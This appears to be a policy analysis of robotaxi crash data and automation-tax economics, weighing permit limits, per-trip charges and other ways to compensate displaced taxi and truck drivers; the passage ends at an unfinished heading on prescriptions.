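By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their number of crashes, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | Range |
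|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The ranges account only for chance variation in the number of Waymo's crashes. The last row is the least certain because it compares about three serious crashes with an expected 58. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

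Waymo builds its human benchmark from police crash records and mileage in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury count, because drivers do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach at 56.7 million miles and also found significant reductions in all three kinds of crash.

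The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, tested Waymo's safety record with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes that companies had reported to federal regulators and judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about roughly 22% of them. Waymo had 64 such crashes in 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Its injury crash rate was 81% lower (68% to 89%).

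Estimates of Waymo's safety advantage depend on the benchmark used for human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo puts that benchmark at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues, who averaged over the whole urbanized area and did not add unreported crashes, put it at 1.27. The estimated reduction in injury crashes is 90% with Waymo's benchmark and 76% with theirs. For crashes of all kinds, Teoh and colleagues found a 35% reduction in San Francisco, while in Austin Waymo's rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, though this was based on only two crashes.

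### The Hunter College report on New York

In New York, robotaxis would mostly replace professional drivers, so the average driver may be the wrong comparison. In July 2026, Sam Schwartz's research program at Hunter College and Open Plans, a group that campaigns to reduce driving, compared Waymo's national record with that of New York's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts. Waymo had about 67% fewer injury crashes per mile, but its rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was 1.5 times as high (Nessen, 2026, *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*).

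The second finding came from comparing three Waymo crashes in 220 million miles with 16 for-hire crashes in 1.75 billion miles. According to *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026), in one of the three, an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light when a Tesla going 98 miles an hour hit the line of cars and pushed another car into the Waymo.

The 16 for-hire crashes were also an undercount. City Journal, a magazine critical of New York's restrictions on robotaxis, pointed out that the taxi commission records only critical injuries, which threaten life or are likely to cause long-term impairment. The for-hire fleet had 15 fatal crashes, so by that count its drivers almost never seriously injured anyone without killing them. Among all vehicles in the city, there were about 13 crashes with deaths or serious injuries for every fatal one.

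The researchers withdrew the safety analysis, citing discrepancies in the city's data and definitions, and published a revised report within weeks. It found that Waymo's cars had 62% fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire vehicles and 87% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, Nessen reported. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now calls Waymo's record encouraging but says it needs more miles in more conditions.

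The 62% figure is the best available for estimating the harm from delay in New York, since it compares Waymo with the drivers it would replace and comes from researchers who were initially skeptical. But Waymo's record comes from other cities, so applying the figure to New York assumes that Waymo's cars would do as well there.

### What the crash data leave uncertain

Waymo's record includes too few deaths to judge how often its cars are involved in fatal crashes. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quotes Matthew Raifman, a Berkeley researcher who calculated that two fatal crashes in 127 million miles gave Waymo a worse record than average American drivers, who cover about 80 million miles per death. By July 2026, Waymo had driven 220 million miles and the count was still two, which made it look better than average. With only two fatal crashes,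 its true rate could plausibly be from one in 30 million miles to one in 900 million. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon, estimates that a clear comparison needs about 2 billion miles.

Waymo's cars and human drivers also use different mixes of roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. This difference matters less in New York, where traffic is slow, though taxis to the airports use highways. Snow is a bigger concern there, because Waymo's data come from cities that get almost none.

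Waymo's cars also often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had no one inside. Empty cars can't explain the whole reduction, because the injury figures include people outside the car, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

Only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. Federal rules required the crash reports that the IIHS researchers used, but the mileage figures came from Waymo. Henry Liu, who leads a transportation research center at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that he wants raw data and controlled experiments before judging. Waymo replied that it already publishes crash and location data. Other companies are harder to assess. General Motors closed its Cruise robotaxi business after a car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet in 2023, and nobody can calculate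 Cruise's crash rate per mile from public data. A city should not assume that every company applying for a permit would match Waymo.

Crash rates also exclude the harm that a stopped car can do. Zipper recounts that many Waymos froze and jammed major intersections during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. California will fine companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). A patient could die because of a shorter blockage, and the crash rates would not include that death.

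### A year of delay in New York

The number of crashes that a delay fails to prevent is roughly:

Crashes = miles delayed × (human crash rate − robotaxi crash rate)

If New York kept out 2,000 robotaxis for a year, at about 147 miles a day each, they would miss 107 million miles of driving. The original Hunter College report put Waymo's rate at 0.71 injury crashes per million miles. If that figure still holds, a 62% reduction implies a rate of about 1.87 for the city's for-hire drivers. The year's delay would therefore mean 107 × (1.87 − 0.71), or about 124, additional injury crashes. The same calculation gives about ten additional crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

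| Crash rates used | Injury crashes not prevented |
|---|---|
| Waymo's own comparison in its five cities | 332 |
| The IIHS study | 130 |
| The revised Hunter College comparison | 124 |
| The same, but with robotaxis crashing twice as often in New York | 48 |

The first row is too high for New York because it uses the higher crash rates of other cities. Even 124 is small compared with the more than 40,000 injury crashes the city has in a typical year. 2,000 cars would be more than half of the roughly 3,500 Waymo had nationwide in July 2026, so the company probably couldn't have sent that many at once.

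The formula assumes that each robotaxi mile replaces a mile by a human driver. But robotaxis drive more empty miles than Ubers do, and some of their passengers would otherwise have taken the subway. In California, Waymo's cars travel 0.71 empty miles for each mile with a passenger. *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo' Traffic* (Kuntzman, 2026) gives a figure of 0.49 for New York's Ubers and Lyfts, and City Journal gives 1.43 for the city's yellow cabs. A robotaxi that carries passengers for a million miles therefore drives 1.71 million miles and has about 1.2 injury crashes. The effect on the city's total injury crashes depends on how those passengers would otherwise have traveled.

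| Trip the robotaxi replaces | Change in injury crashes per million passenger miles |
|---|---|
| Yellow cab | 3.3 fewer |
| Uber or Lyft | 1.6 fewer |
| Passenger's own car | 0.7 fewer |
| Subway, walking or no trip | 1.2 more |

These figures use the same crash rate for all human drivers. If every passenger would otherwise have taken an Uber or Lyft, the year's delay would lead to about 99 additional injury crashes instead of 124. If half would otherwise have taken the subway or not made the trip, it would lead to 11. If none of the trips replaced a car trip, the delay would prevent 76 injury crashes.

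Waymo argues that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% for its cars to increase crashes. This holds only if the cars replace human driving on a large scale, because a Waymo mile that replaces no human-driven mile adds risk. A Waymo manager told Streetsblog NYC (2026) that the company wants to get people out of their personal cars, but the outlet noted that Waymo's cars have not replaced the most dangerous trips.

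Some delay can be worthwhile if it gives a company time to make its cars safer. But a RAND Corporation modeling study cited by Waymo found that deploying cars slightly safer than humans could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. A permit limit meant to compensate drivers is harder to justify on safety grounds, because it holds back cars that have already passed the safety test.

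### Fares and waiting times

Robotaxis have not yet cut fares the way they do in the invented city, from $20 to $12. Zipper reports that many San Franciscans pay more for a Waymo than for a ride with a human driver. Obi, an app that compares ride prices, put the average Waymo fare there at about $20 in spring 2025, against $16 for Uber and $14 for Lyft. The premium shows that some riders value the privacy and comfort. It may also reflect a shortage of robotaxis, which a tight limit on permits would prolong.

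Ride-hailing shows how much riders can gain from a new service. In *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus*, Cohen, Hahn and colleagues (2016) compared how often people accepted UberX rides at different prices and estimated that riders in four US cities gained $2.9 billion in 2015, about $1.60 for every dollar they spent. Robotaxis would add less, because riders already have Uber as well as taxis and would gain only the difference between a robotaxi and the service they use now.

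According to figures in Streetsblog NYC (2026), New Yorkers took about 828,000 Uber, Lyft and yellow cab trips a day in February 2026, or about 300 million a year. A dollar off every fare would save them $300 million a year. Cutting the average wait by two minutes would be worth the same to riders who value their time at $30 an hour. But 2,000 robotaxis would carry only about 7% of those trips, probably too few to lower fares or waits much across the city. The loss from delay would therefore grow with the number of cars the limit keeps out.

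Averages also obscure how much some people benefit. Some blind riders choose Waymo because there is no driver to object to a guide dog, according to a representative of the National Federation of the Blind of Texas on Waymo's blog.

### Extra traffic as a separate reason for a limit

Kuntzman reports that 2,000 robotaxis would add 293,800 vehicle miles a day in New York if all their trips were new, or about 6% of what the city's for-hire fleet drives now. If they only replaced Uber and Lyft trips, they would add about 38,000 miles, or less than 1%. Open Plans, which shares a parent company with Kuntzman's outlet, produced the estimates with the Hunter College program. The revised report still concludes that robotaxis would increase traffic.

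Waymo's cars in California spend about 58% of their waiting time parked, which is harder to do in New York. The Hunter College team estimated that the cars' empty miles would rise by 37% if they parked only a third of the time, according to Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*.

Waymo says its empty mileage is falling as its fleet becomes more efficient. City Journal says empty miles depend on passenger density, so New York's robotaxis might do better than California's. It also calculates that replacing yellow cabs with robotaxis would reduce mileage by nearly a third. The effect on traffic, like the effect on crashes, therefore depends on which trips robotaxis replace. Ride-hailing accounted for about half of the growth in San Francisco's congestion from 2010 to 2016, which gives some reason for caution.

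Traffic could justify a permanent limit or charge on robotaxis, unrelated to compensating drivers. An opinion piece in Streetsblog NYC (2026) suggests mileage caps or congestion fees for robotaxis, along with money to help workers move to other jobs. A per-mile fee addresses traffic better than a limit on the number of cars because it makes companies pay for miles driven without passengers.

### Which permit design loses least

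The cost of delay in New York can be compared only roughly with what delay saves drivers. If the city values preventing an average injury crash at $300,000, and every passenger switched from Uber or Lyft, a robotaxi would prevent about $15,000 worth of crashes a year. Riders would gain perhaps $16,000 if the Bank of Korea's estimate for Seoul held in New York. Keeping out one car for a year would then cost the public about $31,000, not counting any savings to the company.

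If the car would have replaced two drivers who each lost $12,500 a year, keeping it out saves them $25,000, slightly less than the public loses. If half the passengers came from the subway, the public's loss would fall to about $18,000, less than the drivers would save.

A charge of $2.50 on each of the car's 10,000 yearly trips would raise the same $25,000 for the drivers without keeping the car off the road. If the car saves more than the charge, delaying it to protect drivers is hard to justify, because the city can compensate them in full and still have the safer car.

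The table compares the designs over five years in the invented city. It is based on New York's crash rates, three-mile trips, and the assumption that companies could serve the whole market in the first year. "Value lost" is the savings and extra rides the city loses compared with having no limit or charge.

| Design, over five years | Compensation raised | Drivers' losses | Value lost | Injury crashes prevented |
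|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | $0 | $0 | $240 million | 0 |
| Limit fixed at 2 million trips a year | $80 million | $25 million | $160 million | 47 |
| Limit rising from 1 million to 5 million | $120 million | $37.5 million | $120 million | 71 |
| Limit of 5 million from the start | $200 million | $62.5 million | $40 million | 118 |
| Charge of $2 per trip | $65 million | $62.5 million | $2.5 million | 91 |

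The charge loses by far the least value and raises enough to cover the drivers' losses. It prevents 27 fewer crashes than the limit of 5 million because lower fares attract 1.5 million extra trips a year, which are assumed not to replace car trips. At $300,000 each, those crashes are worth about $8 million, much less than the $37.5 million of value that the charge preserves.

The rising limit loses $120 million because it keeps human drivers on trips that machines could make more cheaply, but it spares drivers $25 million in losses compared with the charge. Fan's estimates suggest that a slower change may also help drivers who do lose their work, but that benefit would have to be large to make up the difference.

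Companies need years to build a fleet, so a limit that rises faster than they can add cars doesn't reduce safety or service. A city could both charge for every robotaxi trip and set a rising limit above the growth it expects. The charge would raise the money to compensate drivers, and the limit would matter only if robotaxis arrived faster than drivers could find other work.

Charging by the mile instead of by the trip could also reduce empty driving. In the invented city, $2 a trip comes to about 39 cents per mile driven if a robotaxi drives 0.71 empty miles for each passenger mile. At that rate, a company that drove no more empty miles than New York's Ubers do would pay $1.74 a trip. The fund would get less from each trip, but the streets would have less traffic.

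## How long protection should last, and what else could pay workers

Economists who have modeled whether governments should slow automation mostly recommend a small tax on machines that fades out over a few decades, but they disagree about why. The reason matters for taxis because a machine permit can serve some of the purposes of these taxes but not all of them.

### Why slow automation at all

Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, assume that people choose between routine and non-routine work before they start their careers and can't switch later. Robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. The government wants to help routine workers, but it sees only what people earn. If it treats low earners generously, some highly paid workers will cut their hours and collect the same benefits. A tax on robots raises the pay of routine workers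 relative to everyone else's, so the government can help them while giving highly paid workers less reason to cut their hours. In a simulation of the US economy, the best tax is 5.1% in the decade that starts in 2018, 2.2% in the next and 0.6% in the third. The tax then falls to zero, because everyone who chose an occupation before the robots spread has retired, and the government wants younger people, who can still choose, to do non-routine work.

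The smallest recommended tax comes from Costinot and Werning (2018), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*. They also assume that income taxes are an imperfect way to reduce inequality, but they don't model how robots replace workers. Under their assumptions, the right tax depends mainly on how much robots change wages at each level of the income distribution, which other economists have measured. One study they drew on found that adding one robot per 1,000 workers lowered US wages by about 0.4%. From such estimates they arrive at a tax of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value, according to the MIT News article *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022). They set no end date, but the tax could fall as robots spread, because each additional robot would then affect wages less. Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are right to want a tax but wrong about its size.

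*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo 2024) models workers who can leave a disrupted occupation, but only slowly. US data on routine jobs imply that about 2.7% leave each year, so half would remain after 26 years. Those who stay earn only what the machine costs, including any tax on it. Suppose a robotaxi trip cost $17 and drivers matched that fare. A driver who spends $10 a trip on the car and fuel would keep $7, down from $10 before robotaxis. A 10% tax on the robotaxi would raise the fare to $18.70, and the driver would keep $8.70. Over 5,000 trips a year, the tax would add $8,500 to the driver's earnings.

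Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the United States should have taxed automation at 7.5% to 10% from 1985 to 1995 and reduced the tax to 1% by 2020. Under this policy, workers in disrupted jobs would have lost nothing, instead of the equivalent of 1% to 3% of their well-being. The result depends on how quickly workers can leave those jobs. Starting in 1990, Colombia cut its tariffs by more than a third within two years. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that cutting them so quickly would have been justified only if 20% of workers left the affected jobs each year, but about 3% did.

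Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, recommend taxing automation even if the government doesn't care about inequality. Displaced workers in their model expect their pay to recover but can't borrow as much as they need until then. Companies use the market interest rate to weigh a dollar saved now against one saved later, but a worker with no savings left needs the dollar now far more than that rate implies. Slowing automation raises workers' income in the years when they are short of it. The best tax starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and disappears by about year 25. Automation then takes 22 years instead of 16 to get halfway. Affected workers gain the equivalent of 0.8% of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%.

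Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas are concerned with the companies' own customers. Workers who lose their pay buy less, and each company bears only part of the loss because its rivals bear the rest. A company that refuses to automate gives up the savings and still loses sales when its rivals lay people off. All of them therefore automate more than is good for their combined profits, even if they can see it coming. With illustrative numbers, competitive companies automate twice as many tasks as would maximize those profits. The tax that corrects this is:

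Tax per automated task = λ(1 − η)w(1 − 1/N)

Here w is the wage for the task, λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products, η is the share of lost pay that they recover through new jobs or benefits, and N is the number of companies. If workers spend half their income on the industry's products and recover 30% of lost pay, the tax approaches 35% of the wage as the number of companies grows. With two companies it is 17.5%, and a monopolist owes nothing because it already bears the whole loss. The tax falls as workers recover more of their lost pay, so it would halve if retraining raised η from 30% to 65%.

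The 35% figure makes sense when many industries automate at once, but it fits taxis badly. If a driver earns $10 a trip and spends 2% of that income on taxi rides, a tax of about 14 cents a trip would be justified. The rest of the driver's lost spending hurts grocers and landlords. The basic model also assumes that company owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. If they spend some, the tax should be lower.

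The table applies each model's highest tax to the invented city, where a robotaxi trip costs $12, all 1,000 drivers lose their work and each loses about $12,500 a year.

| Reason for the tax | Highest rate | Charge per trip | Raised per driver per year | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots widen pay gaps | 3.7% | $0.44 | $3,100 | No date |
| Workers can't retrain | 5.1% | $0.61 | $4,200 | After three decades |
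| Workers can't borrow | 7% | $0.84 | $5,700 | About year 25 |
| Workers leave slowly | 10% | $1.20 | $8,000 | Down to 1% after 35 years |
| Companies ignore lost spending | 35% of the wage | $3.50 | $21,400 | When workers recover their income |

The first four taxes would not fully compensate drivers even if the city gave them all the revenue. The economists chose these rates to adjust wages and the pace of automation. A tax that fully compensated drivers would have to be higher, at about $2 a trip in the invented city, or 17% of the machine's cost.

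### What a machine permit can copy

A limit that rises each year can have the same effect as a tax that falls. In the invented city, a limit of 6.7 million trips is equivalent to a 10% tax on the machine's cost, and the limit would rise toward 7 million as the tax fell to zero. A limit of 5 million trips, which earns permit holders the most, is equivalent to a 67% tax. The models that set a tax on the machine's cost do not support a limit that tight.

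Lehr and Restrepo also found no gain from slowing improvement in the technology itself, either for the automation of routine jobs or for competition from Chinese imports. A small tax discourages only the machines that save very little, and the money it raises stays in the economy. Slower progress makes every machine more expensive, and nobody collects the difference. A permit works like the tax as long as somebody collects the rent, while a ban or an approval process that takes years works like slower progress.

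Costinot and Werning's tax changes pay throughout the economy, which a taxi permit cannot do. A permit also cannot make up for the sales that other industries lose when drivers have less to spend.

Much of the case for slowing automation depends on governments being unable to easily identify the people it hurts. Lehr and Restrepo acknowledge that aid for workers in the disrupted occupation would be better than taxing machines, because it wouldn't discourage the use of machines. But they doubt that a government could distinguish these workers from people who lose jobs for ordinary reasons. Rebelo and colleagues and Beraja and Zorzi also assume that the government can't simply pay affected workers what they need.

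A city can mostly identify the taxi drivers to compensate, because it has their license and trip records. That weakens the argument for holding back robotaxis and strengthens the argument for charging them and paying the drivers.

There is still some reason to control the pace of automation, because payments don't create jobs for drivers to move to, and workers in Fan's model adjust less well when AI spreads fast. That supports a loose limit as a safeguard alongside the charge.

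Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, work out how to compensate displaced workers without slowing AI. In their model, AI makes the pay of the engineers and researchers who build it grow faster than the economy, and a tax on that pay is enough to keep displaced workers at their old standard of living. If a monopolist keeps AI scarce to raise its price, fewer workers lose their jobs, but there is less new income to share. A tight limit on permits has the same drawback. The monopolist's profits in the model are also too small at first to pay for compensation, so a city that planned to tax only robotaxi profits could run short in the early years, when drivers first need the money.

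### Taxes, wage insurance and cash

A permit is one of several ways to compensate displaced drivers. The amounts below are for the invented city after robotaxis have replaced all 1,000 drivers.

| Policy | Who receives money | Yearly cost to the public budget | Effect on adoption | Main threat to payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine permits | Whoever holds the permits | None, because riders pay | Slower, depending on the limit | A rival service that needs no permit |
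| Charge per robotaxi trip | Anyone the law names | None, if the charge covers the payments | Stops only trips that save less than the charge | Lawmakers spend the money on something else |
| Wage insurance | Displaced drivers in new, lower-paid jobs | $1.8 million | None | Lawmakers stop funding it |
| Cash of $12,500 a year | Every displaced driver | $12.5 million | None | Lawmakers stop funding it |

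An old objection to taxing automation in general is that nobody can say exactly what counts as a robot. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that skeptics consider such taxes hard to define, administer and justify. The best-known example, in South Korea, was a cut in a tax credit for companies that invest in automation. An evaluation suggested that the cut could be a cost-effective way to create jobs.

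Several American proposals from 2026 would tax the use of AI instead. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) lists a plan from Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, to tax tokens, the units of text that AI models process, and put the money into a fund for workers. Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search engine DuckDuckGo, proposed a 10% surcharge on what customers pay for tokens, with the revenue going into an account reserved for displaced workers. Palmer Luckey, the founder of a defense company, objected that a tax like this would mostly make foreign models more attractive.

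Robotaxis avoid most of these problems. A city can count driverless trips, and passengers can't import cheaper rides from abroad. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, argue that governments should distinguish AI that provides a final service from AI that companies use as productive capital. A taxi ride is usually a final service, so it is one of the easier cases. Beraja and Zorzi note that Nevada already has an excise tax on autonomous vehicles.

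Wage insurance pays workers who take a lower-paid job part of the difference between their old and new wages. The United States offered it to workers aged 50 or older who had lost their jobs to imports. It covered half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) examines such programs for lessons about AI.

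The main advantage of wage insurance over a permit is that it pays more to workers whose new jobs pay less. But it pays nothing to people without a job, who lose the most. If 66% of the invented city's drivers found work at 89% of their old pay, as in the national figures for displaced workers, covering half of each worker's lost pay would give 660 people $2,750 a year. That would cost $1.8 million a year, while the whole group would lose more than $20 million, mostly because the other 340 would have no earnings.

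Cash can reach everyone on the city's list of drivers, whether or not they find work, but it loses its value as compensation if it also goes to people who lost nothing. The $12.5 million that would cover the drivers' losses comes to $12.50 each if it is split among a city of a million people. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a basic income paid to everyone doesn't change how much companies automate, because the payments are the same whatever any company does. They see it as a useful addition to a tax on automation. When the goal is to compensate taxi drivers, it helps that the payments don't slow adoption, because the city gets the safer and cheaper cars right away.

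The budget is the biggest obstacle to both wage insurance and cash. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that wage supplements would have to be worth about $20,000 per affected worker to help as much as their tax does. The national total would be orders of magnitude more than the budget for trade assistance. The invented city would need $20 million, which a $2 charge on robotaxi trips would raise in about a year and a half. New York would need $3.6 billion for its 180,000 licensed drivers.

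Supporters of permits have a good argument against government checks. Riders pay the driver through the fare, so no legislature has to vote for the money each year. Compensation that depends on such votes can easily lapse. On July 1, 2022, Congress let the federal trade assistance program, including its wage insurance, lose the authority to accept new groups of workers. With checks, people who lose work to robotaxis ten years from now would depend on politicians who had promised them nothing.

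But a government can avoid the yearly vote without limiting the number of automated substitutes. The tobacco buyout used ten-year contracts funded by the cigarette companies, and the last payments went out in 2014, as planned. A city could sign similar contracts with its drivers and fund them with a charge per trip. Contracts are also more secure than permits, because they guarantee drivers a fixed sum, while the income from a permit depends on the market. New York's taxi medallions, for example, lost value after Uber arrived.

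### Choosing an end date

Once a permit pays well, its owners have a reason to keep it from expiring. Suppose the invented city limits robotaxis to 5 million trips a year for ten years. In the last year, each of the 1,000 permit holders stands to gain $40,000 from a one-year extension. Riders would lose $48 million in total, or $120 each if there are 400,000 of them. The permit holders would probably hire a lobbyist to seek the extension, while few riders would notice a loss that small.

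Rebelo and colleagues identify a second reason to expect extensions, even if nobody lobbies for them. Their plan for robot taxes works only if the government commits to it. At every later date, the government could help the routine workers of that time by taxing robots more than planned. But if young people expect that, fewer of them will train for other work. A city would face the same temptation in year ten, when some people who became drivers in year five would be losing their jobs. It can reduce the temptation by announcing that only people who were driving before a cutoff date will ever qualify.

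A fixed end date is the easiest rule to understand, but it gives permit holders the most reason to fight for an extension when the date arrives. A limit that rises each year gives them less reason. Suppose the city starts at 5 million trips and adds 200,000 a year, until companies can offer all 7 million trips that riders want. In the tenth year, the fare is $12.80 and each permit holder earns $5,440, so another year at that limit is worth about a seventh as much as another year under the fixed-date rule. Over the ten years, the rising limit raises $246 million instead of $400 million, and the value of the rides that people don't take is $31 million instead of $80 million.

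The city could also let each permit end when its holder reaches retirement age. This follows the same reasoning as taxing robots only while the current generation is still working, and the group that wants an extension would shrink every year. But if the drivers' ages are spread evenly from 25 to 64 and they retire at 65, the last permit would end after 40 years. Limiting permits to drivers aged 50 or older would cut that to 15 years but exclude about 60% of drivers, who would need other help, such as paid training. Each permit should end on a set birthday, because if it ended when the holder stopped driving, people would hold on to their licenses to keep the income, as San Francisco's aging medallion holders did.

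Textile trade has had one temporary protection that outlasted its deadline and another that ended on time. The first began in 1961, when the United States and other importing countries agreed to limit cotton textile imports for one year. In 1962 they agreed to limits for another five years, which they later extended. In 1974 they replaced that arrangement with a broader one that also covered wool and synthetic fibers, and they kept renewing it until 1994.

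The treaty that followed took effect in 1995 and ended on schedule. It required importing countries to bring 16% of their textile trade under normal rules immediately, another 17% in 1998, 18% in 2002 and the remaining 49% on January 1, 2005, when the quotas ended. This time the exporting countries, which had accepted new rules on patents and services in the same package of trade agreements, could have brought a case against any country that kept its quotas.

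But the schedule let importing countries choose which products to free first, and they left the ones that mattered most to their mills until the end. Chinese clothing exports then surged, and the United States and the European Union negotiated new limits with China, the last of which expired in 2008. A city that raised its limit on robotaxis only slightly for nine years and removed it in the tenth would invite new limits in the same way.

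A city can also give robotaxi companies a reason and a means to fight an extension. It could sign agreements with companies that want to enter when the limit ends, take deposits from them, and promise to pay damages if it keeps them out. Setting the date in state law would be safer still, because a city council can't change it. Neither measure is foolproof, since a legislature can usually repeal its own laws, but each makes an extension slower and more expensive.

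How long the limit should last depends on how quickly drivers leave the trade, which a city can measure from license renewals. If 20% leave each year, half are gone in three to four years, and a long limit has little purpose. If 3% leave, half remain after more than 20 years. The right length also depends on what the city promises drivers. Jackson and Kanik find that keeping displaced workers at their old standard of living requires a tax rate that rises at first and then falls as the economy grows. Giving them an equal share of the gains from AI requires a rate that keeps rising, so a city that promised an equal share could never set an end date.

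The limit doesn't have to last until every driver has left, because the payments can continue after it ends. If all 1,000 drivers lost $12,500 a year for 20 years, the total would be $250 million. Ten years of the rising limit would raise $246 million, most of it in the first five years, and interest on the unspent money would more than cover the difference. For this to work, the city would have to collect the rent itself, put it in a fund and owe each driver a fixed yearly payment. Drivers would have no permits to defend, and riders would pay the machine price of $12 in year eleven.

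## Whether the scheme could work outside taxis

Machine permits suit taxis for four reasons. The machine is a car, so a city can count it. The ride has to start where the passenger is, so a company can't provide it from another state or country. Police can stop a car that has no permit. And in cities like New York, a limited number of medallions already have owners, who could receive the new permits or sell their medallions to robotaxi companies.

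Few other occupations meet all four conditions.

| Work | Can a state count the machines? | Must customers buy locally? | Can a state catch a machine without a permit? | Are there existing licenses to sell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxis | Yes, each car | Yes | Yes, on the street | Yes, where cities issue medallions |
| Trucking | Yes, each truck | No | Mostly, at inspections | No |
| Prescribing | No, but it can count prescriptions | Partly | Yes, at the pharmacy | No |
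| Therapy | No | No | Rarely | No |
| Law | No, but courts can count filings | Partly | Only in court | No |

Software is hard to count in a way that limits its use. A robotaxi carries one party at a time, so a limit on cars also limits rides, but one AI system can draft wills for thousands of people in the same hour. If a state allowed only ten such systems, each could serve the whole state, and competition could push the price of a will close to the cost of running the software. The permits would then be worth almost nothing, as they are in the invented city when the limit is 7 million trips or more.

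Professional licenses wouldn't work for this scheme, because holders can't sell them and states issue them to everyone who qualifies. A state could create a new, saleable permit and give it to existing professionals. In medicine, that would give a valuable asset to physicians, who are among the best-paid workers in the country, and nothing to their receptionists.

### Trucks cross state lines

A state can count trucks as easily as taxis, but it doesn't control the market they serve. If California charged a lot for driverless truck permits, companies could move their depots to Arizona. Since 1994, federal law has also barred states from regulating the prices, routes or services of trucking companies, though states can still make safety rules. A limit on driverless trucks to raise money for drivers would probably be illegal unless Congress set it.

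The trucking industry once had something close to a medallion. From 1935 the federal government restricted which companies could haul freight between which places, and companies bought and sold these rights. The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 let in new competitors, and the rights lost nearly all their value, for which Congress paid the owners nothing. Drivers had never owned the rights, but their union had won part of the extra profits from limited competition as higher wages. The economist Nancy Rose found in 1987 that union drivers' pay advantage over nonunion drivers fell from about 50% to less than 30% after deregulation.

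Unions now ask for a human in the cab of driverless trucks. In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill to require one in trucks over 10,000 pounds. A Teamsters official called the bill critical to protecting "thousands of truck-driving jobs" (Britschgi 2023, *California Considers Union-Backed Bill Requiring Driverless Trucks To Have a Driver*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then vetoed a nearly identical bill in September 2024 (Lockridge 2024). A narrower bill, covering deliveries to homes and businesses, passed the Assembly in May 2025. The Senate moved it to the inactive file that September (LegiScan 2025, *CA AB33*), and the legislature's two-year session has since ended.

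California's Department of Motor Vehicles instead lifted the ban on testing heavy autonomous trucks in April 2026, as it announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must complete 500,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before it can apply to operate commercially, Trucking Dive reported. In August the department gave the first test permits to Aurora and Kodiak. According to Popa's *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (2026), the Teamsters had asked a court days earlier to repeal the rules, arguing that the department had not properly studied their economic impact.

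Other states have set end dates for their restrictions. Kentucky's 2024 law required a human driver in autonomous trucks over 62,000 pounds until July 31, 2026, according to LegiScan's *KY HB7* (2024). In 2025, Colorado's governor vetoed a human-driver bill, the trade magazine Land Line reported. Colorado then enacted a 2026 law on automated commercial vehicles that includes a prohibition expiring on September 1, 2031. The head of the state patrol must recommend by November 2030 whether to continue the prohibition, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles*. Most taxi proposals have no such end date, but Colorado's review will look at highway safety, not changes in drivers' pay.

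Unions have often fared just as well by blocking bills in states that have passed nothing. Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026) reported that legislation to expand driverless vehicles had stalled in at least eight states in 2026. Federal legislation had not cleared Congress by May.

A human-driver rule for trucks, like a monitor rule for robotaxis, pays only the people in the cab. It may also remove much of the advantage of automation. Federal rules generally let a truck driver drive for 11 hours before taking 10 hours off. If regulators counted monitoring as driving, a truck that could run all night would have to park while its monitor slept.

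Truck drivers may need less compensation than taxi drivers if automated trucks are adopted slowly. Britschgi cites a 2022 report from the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, which predicted that companies would lay off drivers only if adoption was fast. Under slow or medium adoption, it predicted, they would not replace drivers who retired.

### Prescriptions pass through a pharmacy

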